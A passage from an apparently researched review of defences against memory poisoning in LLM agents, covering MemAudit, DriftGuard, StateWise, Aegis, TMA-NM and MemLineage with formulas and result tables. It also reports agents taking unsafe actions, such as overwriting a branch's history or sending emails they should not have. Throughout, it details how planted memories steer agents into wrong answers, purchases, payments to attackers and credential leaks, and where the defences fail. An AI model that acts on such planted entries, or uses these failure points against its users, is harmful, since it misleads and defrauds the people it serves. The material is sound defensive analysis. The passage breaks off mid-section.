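Replay can also miss a memory when several others support the same harmful answer. Tan and colleagues therefore add a score that doesn't depend on any particular failure. They link each memory to others close to it in meaning, and a small language model judges whether the linked memories contradict each other. A memory's score is

$$\text{contradiction}(m_i) = \sum_{m_j \in N(m_i)} w(m_i, m_j)\,\text{sim}(m_i, m_j)$$

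where $N(m_i)$ is the set of linked memories, $w$ is the strength of the contradiction and $\text{sim}$ is the similarity in meaning.

Suppose each contradiction has strength 1 and the entries about travel providers have a similarity of 0.8. If four entries name the company's portal, the false entry scores 3.2 and each portal entry scores 0.8. If only one entry names the portal, both it and the false entry score 0.8, because a contradiction counts equally against both entries. If no entry names the portal, the false entry scores 0.

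MemAudit scales both scores and combines them:

$$\text{suspicion}(m_i) = 0.6 \times \text{influence}(m_i) + 0.4 \times \text{contradiction}(m_i)$$

If each score is scaled so that its highest value is 1, the false provider entry, which has no contradictions, gets 0.6. The most contradictory entry in the store might be the user's real move to Bristol, which conflicts with older entries about Leeds. It had no influence on the travel advice, so it gets 0.4. The false entry correctly ranks first, but MemAudit removes the top-ranked memories, and a defender who removed two would also lose the correct address.

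### Attack success before and after the audit

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on memories planted by the MINJA attack, using the older models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. In the question-answering task, the planted memories make the assistant give the wrong answer to certain multiple-choice questions. In the shopping task, they steer it to buy one brand of dental product. Tan and colleagues compared MemAudit with three simpler ways of choosing which memories to remove, and every method removed the same number. The table gives attack success as a percentage.

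| Task and model | Before | Random removal | Most often retrieved | Contradiction filter | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 69.2 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 67.7 | 0.0 |
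| Shopping, DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 66.2 | 79.1 | 0.0 |

The contradiction filter removes the memories that most contradict their closest neighbours. On questions, it cut attack success only from 70% to 58% with GPT-4o, and raised it with the other two models. Contradiction alone is a weak sign that a memory is false, even when a large part of the store is poisoned.

On questions with GPT-4o, influence alone cut attack success to 32%, and the contradiction graph alone cut it to 46%. MemAudit reached 0% only when it combined the two with a weight of 0.6 on influence. Attack success was 34% at a weight of 0.4 and 29% at 0.8. With the other models, it also dropped sharply at 0.6. Tan and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose the weight, so a defender with a different memory store can't count on reaching 0%.

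They also don't report how many true memories MemAudit removed, so its recall can't be compared with a false positive rate. They don't report how well the assistant then answered questions that the attack didn't target, either.

The stores in these tests were heavily poisoned. Planted memories made up 20% of the store in the question-answering task and 15% in the shopping task. In a store of 500 entries, that would be 75 to 100 false ones. MemAudit gets worse as the share rises:

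| Task | Poisoned share | Attack success after the audit, by model (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Questions | 20% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Questions | 25% | 60%, 40%, 70% |
| Questions | 50% | 90%, 100%, 100% |
| Shopping | 15% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Shopping | 24% | 86.7%, 80%, 86.7% |

The figure for DeepSeek-V3 at 20% is 0% here and 10% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Tan and colleagues think that, beyond some point, the planted memories support one another, so removing one changes little and they no longer look like exceptions in the graph.

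A single false fact makes up only 0.2% of the travel store, while the lowest nonzero share of poison in MemAudit's tests was 10%. The influence score should work well with a single false entry, since no other entry can stand in for it, but the contradiction score may not help at all. The harm score is the bigger difficulty, because it has to detect the failure before there is anything to replay.

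### Somebody has to notice the harm

MemAudit's harm score depends on prior knowledge of what the attack looks like, though not of which memories are poisoned. For questions, it counts an answer as harmful if the letter is one that only the attack produces. For shopping, it counts a purchase as harmful if the assistant buys the attacker's product.

An auditor of the travel assistant would need a score that equals 1 when the assistant recommends the wrong provider, and defining that score requires knowing the right provider. If an employee pays ABC Travel Support and no ticket arrives, the harm is obvious and an audit can begin, but the executive who chose Relecloud on the assistant's advice may never have a reason to request one. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MemAudit can't repair failures that nobody detects. MemAudit also needs the set of retrieved memories, which the defender must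 reconstruct if nobody logged it.

Investigators who know that a failure occurred can still misidentify its cause. Ahad and colleagues tested three published log-analysis methods on 64 failures with a confirmed cause in memory, and one method attributed all 64 to the model. That diagnosis would lead a company to retrain the model and leave the memory entry in place.

Their own replay test did much better, and its results are some of the best evidence on single entries. It used the false policies described earlier, which lead a team of agents to include customer or patient identifiers in reports. The test removes one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often. After each removal, it reruns the task several times and takes the majority result, stopping when the identifiers disappear from the report. It found the planted policy in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where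 the violation could be reproduced. In the other three, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the policy was removed, apparently because other clinical text in the store had led it to do so.

The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 19%. The test's design also helps keep the rate low, because the test stops if the first rerun shows no violation.

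The planted policies are close to plain false facts, and text classifiers trained to recognise memory poisoning missed all of them. Replay succeeded because the harm was easy to define. A program can check whether a report contains a customer's account number, but it can't check whether a travel provider is genuine without a list of genuine providers.

### DriftGuard: predicting the result of a replay

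Replaying a task after harm occurs is too late to protect the first victim, and replaying it before every action is slow. *DriftGuard* does the replays in a training stage instead.

Its example is an agent that books flights. Before it searches and pays, it retrieves five memories. One is harmless but looks suspicious, because its wording is unusual and it scores high on relevance. Another looks routine but tells the agent to send payments to an attacker's address. The agent uses that address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Neutralising the suspicious-looking memory changes nothing, while neutralising the routine-looking one stops the leak.

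During training, DriftGuard saves the state of a task just before an action and continues from that point twice. One run uses the memories as they are. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol has rewritten one memory to take out anything harmful. DriftGuard then compares the two runs and gives the memory four yes-or-no labels:

| Label | With the original memory | With the rewritten memory |
|---|---|---|
| Action change | The agent takes some action | It uses a different tool, different details or a different order of steps |
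| Attack removal | The attack succeeds | The attack fails |
| Violation removal | The agent breaks a rule of the task | It doesn't break the rule |
| Task recovery | The user's task fails | The task succeeds |

The last three labels count only improvements. A rewrite that causes an attack or ruins a task isn't evidence against the original memory. DriftGuard repeats each pair of runs three times and keeps the majority label, which guards against chance differences.

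A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, then learns to predict the four labels from the request, the steps so far, the other memories and the memory in question, all of which are available before the action. When the assistant is in use, the model gives each retrieved memory a probability for each label, and DriftGuard takes the highest as the memory's risk. If the risk reaches a set threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the assistant sees it.

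In tests on AgentPoison, leaving out the agent's steps so far lowered DriftGuard's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks harmful memories above others, from 0.61 to 0.47. A memory about payments is more dangerous when the agent is about to pay, and a detector that judges only the memory's text can't take that into account.

### Accuracy, false flags and speed

DriftGuard measured detection with three agent models: Gemma 4 12B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna when each detector flags 10% of the good memories by mistake. The precision figures can be calculated from the other columns. A memory counts as "harmful" if the replays gave it at least one of the four labels.

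| Test set | Harmful share of memories | DriftGuard's recall | DriftGuard's precision | Claude Opus 5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 31% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 46% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 19% | 40% |

Claude Opus 5 received the same information plus some labelled examples, and it was the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison. DriftGuard's recall with the other two agents was between 48% and 66%. MPBench covers six classes of attack, so its lower figures may better indicate performance against an unfamiliar attack.

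A 10% false positive rate is high for everyday use. The agents in these tests retrieved four memories at a time, so DriftGuard would wrongly flag an average of about 0.4 true memories per retrieval. An employee who made 20 requests a day would see about 160 false flags in 20 working days, many of them for the same entries. If the cancelled flight came up once in that time and DriftGuard's recall for the false provider was 55%, about 0.3% of its flags over the month would be correct.

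A false flag matters less here than in an audit, because DriftGuard rewrites the memory instead of asking someone to review it. But when the threshold was so low that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote nearly every memory, the agents' success at their tasks collapsed. The thresholds that worked best were also low, between 0.033 and 0.093, so DriftGuard always sent a memory with a predicted risk of one in ten for rewriting. *DriftGuard* doesn't report what share of good memories this affected.

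DriftGuard worked well against instructions and forged experiences. On Mem2ActBench, a test of agents that use tools and long-term memory, three attacks succeeded 47%, 48% and 77% of the time without a defence. DriftGuard cut those rates to 5%, 4% and 3%, while A-MemGuard cut them to 10%, 14% and 12%. The agents also completed more of their tasks, up from 12% to 56% in the worst case, because the attacks had been interfering with their work.

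DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds to each task, compared with 6.2 for A-MemGuard and 8.5 for a language model that inspected each memory. Rewriting took about 80% of DriftGuard's time. Running the replays live took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard, so a defender has reason to use the prediction instead.

### The rewrite keeps the false fact

DriftGuard is less promising against a false fact that contains no instruction. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol for rewriting, with a prompt to remove malicious instructions and rules that wait for a trigger, preserve harmless factual information, and add no new facts. "ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider" contains no instruction and no trigger. Unless the model has information that the provider is fake, it will probably treat the sentence as factual information and keep it.

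That would affect training as well as use. If the rewritten memory still names ABC Travel Support, both runs end the same way and the memory gets none of the four labels. DriftGuard also discards a pair of runs when the rewriting fails to remove the suspected cause. The prediction model would therefore be trained on few plain false facts labelled as harmful. If it flagged one anyway, GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrite would still contain the false claim.

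The payment address in the airline case is easier to catch than the wrong number of playlists, because an unfamiliar destination for money looks suspicious to a rewriting model whether or not the claim is true, and a playlist count doesn't.

In one experiment, an agent had to look up a past transaction by its code. Three of the four retrieved memories contained a planted rule that replaced the code with a wrong one, and the fourth held the correct code. DriftGuard flagged the three, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the rule, and the agent used the correct code. This repair depended on the correct code being in the store. If the store had held only a wrong code, stated as a plain fact, removing instructions would have left the agent with no other code to use.

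### True preferences have influence too

A defender could avoid the rewriting problem by deleting the memory, as MemAudit does, and watching for any change in the assistant's behaviour. This would flag ABC Travel Support, but also every true memory that affects behaviour as it should.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to book a flight, and the store contains a true preference for aisle seats. The assistant books 14C with this entry, but if the entry is deleted, the airline assigns a middle seat. The preference counts as influential because deleting it changes the booking. If somebody had planted a false preference for window seats, deleting that entry would change the booking by about the same amount. Influence measures how much the assistant relies on an entry, and an assistant with a good memory relies on many true entries.

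DriftGuard's task-recovery label and MemAudit's harm score do separate true memories from false ones, because both depend on whether the result was right. A benchmark includes the right result, but when an assistant books a flight for an employee, only the employee knows what the right booking is.

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats influence and truth as separate questions. The system is for coding agents, which keep records such as which version of a program a project uses or which branches of the code have restrictions. When an agent proposes an action, StateWise removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record is "decision-critical", but it "can be valid or defective". StateWise then checks each decision-critical record. If a program can observe the fact, StateWise looks it up without changing anything.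 If the fact depends on what the developer wants, StateWise asks the developer a specific question. It writes any correction back to the store and has the agent plan again.

In the StateWise example, a branch has no restrictions according to a stored record, which was once true. If the agent acted on this record, it would overwrite the branch's history. StateWise looks up the branch's current settings and corrects the record, so the agent proposes its change for review instead.

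Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, changing one record in each, so it is one of the closest tests to the case of a single false fact. However, the errors didn't come from an attacker.

| State of the one record | Correct and safe outcomes | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

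One wrong record cut the success rate by more than half. Removing it prevented most of the unsafe actions but barely improved the success rate, because the agent still lacked the information it needed. In the cancelled flight example, deleting the false provider would likewise protect the employee from ABC Travel Support, but the assistant still couldn't tell them whom to call.

Most of the correct outcomes depended on the check on truth. When Peng and colleagues switched off only that check, the share of correct outcomes fell by 78.7 percentage points. On a second set of 150 tasks, asking the developer to approve each action prevented every unsafe action but left only 36% of outcomes correct, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. An approver sees the action but not the record that led to it. With a general reminder to check current information, the agent checked something in 105 of the 150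 tasks, but only 42% of outcomes were correct.

StateWise works on code projects, where most facts can be checked by inspection. The developers in the tests were also simulated, so the results don't show how often real developers would answer, or answer correctly. A personal assistant would have to check more facts by asking the user. Replay still makes that practical. If three of the 15 retrieved entries affect the travel advice, the employee has to confirm only those three facts, when they matter, and can skip the other 497.

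Some of the errors this finds will not come from an attacker. Peng and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 probable cases in which an agent kept using outdated information after evidence had contradicted it. A defender looking for poisoning would count these as false alarms, but the user would want most of them corrected.

### Copies hide each other

Removing one entry at a time fails when another entry contains the same claim. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem with three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the team's score at 14, so each agent's measured contribution is 14 − 14 = 0. Likewise, if two memory entries name ABC Travel Support, removing either one leaves the recommendation in place, so both have a measured influence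 of 0.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect in long documents, where a chart and a sentence may state the same figure. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and hid the fact in either one location or all of them. Across four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when one location was hidden but not when all were. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, and a document isn't a memory store. But someone who hid only one location would have wrongly concluded that about half of these answers didn't depend on the fact.

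A single false entry has no copies when it enters the store, but it may gain one as soon as the assistant acts on it and saves a record of the booking. This is a problem for MemAudit because it starts only after somebody has noticed harm, and the booking that alerts the employee may also create the second entry that hides the first. The Aegis test had three false entries for each question, which would have hidden one another from the start.

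The remedy is to remove entries in groups. Gao and colleagues give a formula for pairs. If $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the changes in the response after removing each memory alone, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change after removing both, the interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

A changed answer scores 1 and an unchanged one scores 0. For two copies of the false provider, removing either copy alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the answer, so $\Omega = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. For two fragments that do harm only in combination, removing either one stops the harm, so $\Omega = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. A pair with a negative score deserves attention because removing one entry at a time would not have exposed either of them.

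Testing every pair among 15 retrieved memories takes 105 extra replays, and testing every group of three takes another 455. Gao and colleagues already knew which memories were planted when they removed them. Removal restored the clean answer in 95.7% of cases with a single planted entry and 88.9% of cases with several fragments. Those rates measure only how well removal repairs the damage, and a defender still has to find the right group.

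Finding copies first takes less computation. When Yuan and colleagues hid a fact together with the copies that software had found, they closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding all of them. In the travel store, a defender could replay the cancelled-flight task once, without every entry that mentions ABC Travel Support. A text search for the name finds all of these entries, but the defender has to suspect that name already or repeat the search and replay for every name in the answer.

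## Judging a memory by its source: ranking and origin labels

Replaying the cancelled flight can show which entry led the assistant to ABC Travel Support, but not whether ABC Travel Support is genuine. Methods based on provenance don't determine that either. They limit what an entry may influence according to who supplied it. The claim about ABC Travel Support came from an unknown web page, so the assistant could rank it below anything the employee has said, or refuse to make payments based on it, whether or not it is true.

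Judging a memory by its source is practical because the assistant's software can identify how each piece of text reached it. Aegis gives every entry a trust level based on the channel it arrived through. Messages from the user and the developer's settings get the higher levels, while web pages, tool output and text from other agents count as untrusted. A program that writes to memory can choose a lower level than its own but never a higher one. Karunanidhi stresses that the level doesn't indicate truth, since an untrusted entry may be accurate and a trusted one wrong. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, makes the same distinction by counting a failure of authority whenever an assistant lets a weaker source override a stronger one, even if the weaker source is right.

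A source label can shorten a defender's search. Suppose 50 of the 500 entries in the travel store, including the false one, came from outside sources. Flagging all 50 would catch the false entry, with a false positive rate of 9.8% and a precision of 2%. That is poor for an automatic detector, but an employee can read 50 entries in one sitting. The label helps less as the share of outside entries grows, and it helps only if the false entry is among them.

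### The Aegis ranking formula

Aegis uses the trust level when it ranks entries for retrieval. Its score for an entry $m$ and a question $q$ is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q,m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m) + \dots$$

$\text{sim}$ is the similarity in meaning, $\tau$ is the trust level, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are their weights. The remaining terms cover factors such as the entry's age, and the comparison below treats them as equal for both entries. An untrusted entry has a $\tau$ of 0, and an ordinary entry from the user's own conversations has a $\tau$ of 0.7.

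An untrusted entry therefore starts $0.7 \times w_t$ behind and can catch up only by being closer in meaning to the question. The lead in similarity that it needs is

$$\text{margin} = \frac{w_t \times 0.7}{w_s}$$

Aegis shipped with $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false entries in Karunanidhi's test were about 0.32 closer to the questions than the true evidence was, so the trust term could not offset the difference. Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which gives a margin of 0.544.

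Suppose the false travel entry has a similarity of 0.80 to the question about the cancelled flight, and the entry that names the company's portal has one of 0.48.

| Entry | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC Travel Support, from a web page | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Corporate Travel Portal, from the employee | 0.48 | 0.393 | 0.461 |

The results matched the arithmetic. Without ranking by source, the false entries cut Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers from 102 of 120 to 36. With the shipped weights, it answered 38 correctly (an accuracy of 0.317), and a false entry still ranked first for 87% of the questions. With the raised weights, it answered 57 correctly (0.475), recovering 21 of the 66 lost answers. A false entry then ranked first for only 2% of questions, but false entries still filled about 1.3 of the 15 retrieved places on average.

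### When the true answer is untrusted

In that test, only the false entries had the untrusted label, so the label alone was enough to identify them. Karunanidhi ran two more tests to see what happens when it isn't.

In the first, 18.7% of the store was genuine conversation that also had the untrusted label, so about 94% of untrusted entries were harmless. Raising the weights still increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. But none of these genuine entries contained an answer, so ranking them lower also reduced irrelevant results. A defender could therefore expect 0.700 at most.

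The second test had no false entries. The entries that contained the answers had the untrusted label, as they might if the user had received the information by email. Without ranking by source, the model answered 103 of 120 questions correctly. With the raised weights, it answered only 5 correctly, because no entry with an answer reached the top 15 for any question. It said that it didn't know in 96% of its answers. That is less dangerous than giving a false answer, but the user still can't get the information from the memory.

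In the travel example, suppose the portal entry came from a web page and still has a similarity of 0.48. At the raised weights it scores 0.216. A trusted entry starts with 0.245 before Aegis adds anything for similarity, so a trusted entry on any subject would outrank it. The false entries in the earlier test scored higher because their wording closely matched the questions. At the same weights, the ranking shut out true untrusted evidence more thoroughly than it shut out false entries written to be found.

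Karunanidhi points out that an attacker could use this to hide a genuine fact by arranging for it to arrive through an untrusted channel. A cautious developer could also hide genuine facts by accident. This would badly affect a travel assistant, since airlines announce cancellations by email and on their websites. Few real stores would be as extreme as the second test, but the loss should be roughly proportional, so if 10% of the answers a user needs are in untrusted entries, the assistant would lose about that share.

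Karunanidhi tested only these two settings of the weights, with one method of measuring similarity, but argues that no setting in between would work. A trust weight strong enough to cancel the attacker's 0.32 lead in similarity would also push a true entry from an untrusted source below every trusted entry whose similarity is up to 0.32 lower. A store of 250 entries usually contains many such trusted entries.

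*MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, first removes entries that the agent has no permission to read, then multiplies similarity by trust instead of adding them. If untrusted entries had a trust value of 0.5 and trusted ones a value of 1, the false travel entry would score 0.40 and the portal entry 0.48. Trust would add nothing to the scores of unrelated entries, which avoids the worst of the collapse. But a true untrusted entry with a similarity of 0.48 would score 0.24, so a trusted entry half as similar would tie with it.

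### A quota for untrusted entries

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust term with a quota. Untrusted entries could take at most a fixed number of the retrieved places, whatever their scores. An attacker couldn't win places beyond that limit by writing a closer match, and true evidence from an untrusted source could still be retrieved. Karunanidhi has not built or tested the quota.

The effect of a quota would depend heavily on its size. The false entries in the undefended test took only three of the 15 places, so a quota of three would have changed nothing. A quota of one would limit a flood of false entries, but entries from the same kind of source would still be ranked by similarity, and a false entry worded like the question would probably rank above a true one. A quota therefore does little against a single false fact, which needs only one place.

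### How memory software loses the source

Quotas and ranking by source both need a correct label that is still attached when the assistant reads the entry. Memory products often fail to keep it attached. Kwon tested this with an assistant that decides whether to grant, deny or escalate requests for access to a company's resources. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice, an employee, is a viewer, but in an earlier session somebody mentions in passing that she has become an admin.

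Two commercial-style products, Mem0 and LangMem, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn that session into stored facts. For all five phrasings that Kwon tried, both stored the promotion as a plain fact with no record of who had said it. One phrasing put the remark in the middle of a complaint about a coffee machine, and Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." A third store, the control, kept the conversation word for word and always recorded the speaker.

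Kwon describes the original remarks as hedged, but the five phrasings contain no "probably" or "I think", so this result is mainly about losing track of who made the claim. A smaller test of Zep, which stores facts as a graph of dated relationships, gives better evidence about hedges. Across 12 made-up people, Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as a definite fact. It dropped the speaker from an attributed claim in all 12 cases and recorded a rumour as fact in 11.

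Kwon then skipped the memory software and gave five models the same false claim in different wordings. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B are older models. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| How the memory states that Alice is an admin | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
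| As a plain fact | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| As something a user states | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| As a fact from the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% depends on the mix of requests and is the same for every model because they all granted everything an admin could have. The important result is the difference between rows. Naming a user as the source made almost no difference except with Haiku, but wording that expressed doubt made a large difference. However, four of the five models treated "reportedly an admin" exactly like a plain fact.

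Writing the source into the text of an entry is weak protection. The model treats "a user states that ABC Travel Support is the official provider" much like the claim alone, and it accepts a false claim of authority just as readily. Keeping the original words doesn't reliably help either. With the word-for-word store and no other warning, only Sonnet 4.6 did not grant Alice's requests. The other four models granted 72% of them, the same share as with Mem0.

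The same failure occurs without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an admin but lost the role in a session that the memory software didn't process. Both products kept the old promotion as a current fact, and Sonnet 4.6 granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came in the same session, both products recorded it and the assistant granted none. Each test had only 16 requests.

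Kwon tried two remedies. The first was to tell the extraction model to preserve hedges and attributions. This cut wrong grants based on rumours from 45% to 10%, and the assistant still acted on definite statements. An attacker can defeat this remedy by stating a lie confidently. The second was to give the assistant a reliable staff directory to check against, and three models then made no wrong grants or needless escalations.

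Other studies have found that source information can be lost at different points. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reads untrusted content during one task and consolidates it into memory. Consolidation can remove the suspicious wording and the record of the source but keep the part that prompts an action. Memories that Qwen2.5-14B had consolidated this way led to the attacker's action in 93% of synthetic cases. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which consolidation kept a claim but erased the limits on who could act on it, and work in which memory software recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attack.

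Assistants without persistent memory can also lose track of where information came from. When a session grows too long, the software summarises it, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that flattening everything into one summary inevitably loses the record of who said what. A developer can add a check at the point where a memory manager chooses what to store, but a summariser has to process the whole session.

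### Fixing the origin at the moment of writing

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, concludes that the software must fix an entry's origin when it writes the entry, and keep that record where no later rewriting can reach it. Louck's target is any defence whose judgement an attacker can improve by changing the form of the content. If $D(x)$ is the trust label that a defence gives to entry $x$, and $t$ is some way of transforming the entry, the defence is "malleable" when, for some $x$ and $t$,

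$$D(t(x)) > D(x)$$

even though no trusted party has vouched for anything. Louck considers three transformations. The assistant may summarise untrusted text in its own words, so that the note looks like its own. A trusted tool may repeat untrusted text. Or several planted entries may agree with one another and pass for independent confirmation.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, sets each entry's authority from the channel it came through:

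| Origin of the entry | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | Drive an action |
| The assistant's own notes | Inform an answer |
| Outside content | Neither drive an action nor gain authority by being rewritten |

Anything that the assistant or a tool derives from outside content inherits the outside label. Before a payment or other consequential action, the software checks where the important value, such as the payee, came from. If it came from outside content, the action goes ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. Two services from the same vendor don't count as independent.

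Suppose the travel assistant tries to send booking details to ABC Travel Support. The address comes from a web page, so the software looks for confirmation, perhaps in the supplier register and the finance system. Neither lists the provider, so the assistant has to ask the employee. If the software tracked where the name came from, the later record that the user booked through ABC Travel Support would also be labelled as coming from outside. That would help with copies that hide each other's effects during replay.

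Louck proved three results by having a program check every possible state of a small model, with three memory entries and up to two sessions. First, any gate that relies on an entry's content, or on a record of ancestry that a rewrite can break, lets some disguised entry trigger an action. Second, the security rule fails if an entry's origin is not fixed when the entry is written. Third, the rule holds in all 3,270 reachable states if the origin is fixed and the two-source requirement applies. A further check extends the third result towards memories of any size, though part of that extension is argued by hand.

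The proofs assume that the software labels every channel correctly and that the attacker doesn't control the user's approvals. Karunanidhi also relies on correct labels, and acknowledges that Louck's result makes this a serious condition.

Louck compared TMA-NM with four alternatives on eight older models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks ended in actions such as payments, purchases or changes to settings. The table gives percentages.

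| Defence | Attack succeeds, entry stored as it arrived | Attack succeeds, origin disguised | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Following recorded ancestry | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Tracking origins within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
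| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The zeros for TMA-NM come from 192 trials of each kind, so the true rate is probably below 2%. They are also nearly inevitable, because the rule forbids the same actions that are counted as successful attacks in the test. The test mostly confirms that the software applied the rule consistently whatever the model tried to do. The protection also held when Louck connected TMA-NM to Mem0, because TMA-NM keeps its labels in its own log, where Mem0's rewriting can't alter them. The undefended assistant took the attacker's action in 50% of 96 runs and the protected one in none.

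The drawback, shown in the last column, is that every legitimate action that relies on an outside source needs two confirmations or a question to the user. When Louck removed the confirmation route, the task completion rate fell from 96% to 77%. Nobody has measured how often two independent sources exist for an ordinary request, such as paying a new hotel whose details arrived by email.

False-fact poisoning often gets past this system because it needn't involve any action by the assistant. Louck says that TMA-NM doesn't stop untrusted memories from slanting an answer, and this stayed common in the tests under every defence. The assistant could still recommend ABC Travel Support, and the employee could phone the number. The executive who chose Relecloud also signed the contract outside the assistant. However, TMA-NM shows untrusted memories with their source, and a label such as "from an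 unknown web page" may influence a person more than an attribution influenced Kwon's models.

### Signed entries and family trees: MemLineage

Carrying a label through every rewrite requires deciding which entries shaped each new one. If an assistant reads one web page and then writes ten notes, treating all ten as untrusted is safest, but most of them may have nothing to do with the page. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records the connections between entries in more detail.

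In their system the software signs each entry with a cryptographic key that belongs to its writer, so nobody can alter the entry or its label unnoticed. A log that only allows additions keeps a record of every entry, including deleted ones. The software also stores the new entry's "parents", the memories that were in front of the model when it wrote the entry, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it contributed. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content. A new entry takes the worst level among its strong parents:

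$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \theta} \text{trust}(p)$$

where $w(p,c)$ is the weight of parent $p$ in entry $c$ and $\theta$ is a threshold. If the false provider came from a web page at level 3, and the assistant later folds it into a summary of travel contacts with a weight of 0.9, the summary is also at level 3. The assistant can still read the summary and answer from it, but a gate blocks payments and other sensitive actions that depend on it.

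The signature alone isn't enough, because an assistant that summarises a hostile page validly signs the summary as its own work. In a scripted test of three attacks, signatures stopped only the one in which an unregistered writer had planted the entry, while the full system stopped all three. In a test with live models, the assistant summarised a vendor's document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. GPT-5.3 Codex then sent an email it shouldn't have in five of 20 trials without protection and in none of 20 with MemLineage. GPT-5.4 mini did so in two of ten trials without protection and in none of ten with it. The samples are small, and even with no failures in 20 trials, the true rate could still be 16%.

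The gate also checks individual details of an action. In 13 scripted cases, the assistant had both trusted and untrusted text in its context when it attempted a sensitive action. A rule that blocked the action whenever any untrusted text was present stopped all 13. When the gate instead checked each detail separately and replaced a planted payee with the one on a trusted bill, it kept out every planted value and still completed nine of the tasks.

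MemLineage's weak point is that it trusts entries with no strong parent by default. Weights can fade as the assistant rewrites its own notes. In an example from Ouyang and Hou, the first rewrite has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 0.7 times the previous weight. By the fifth rewrite the weight is about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the outside label disappears. An attacker could also get the assistant to save a note without recording its parent. Ouyang and Hou offer a strict setting that blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocks a genuine reminder that the user saved directly.

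Louck's figure of 47% for recorded ancestry, in the table above, comes from an imitation of this approach in which a summary breaks the connection to its source. In Ouyang and Hou's own two-session test, the software recorded the connection and the label survived. The approach therefore depends on the software recording every parent. When Louck made the imitation block anything of unclear origin, disguised summaries stopped working, but text that a trusted tool had repeated still got through 74% of the time. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

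### Trusted sources that are wrong

An entry can be false even when its origin label is correct. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied this problem with an organisation's own outdated rules. In nine scenarios, such as approving a software release, they loaded five memory systems with an old policy that allowed something and a new policy that forbids it. They then gave the resulting memories to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

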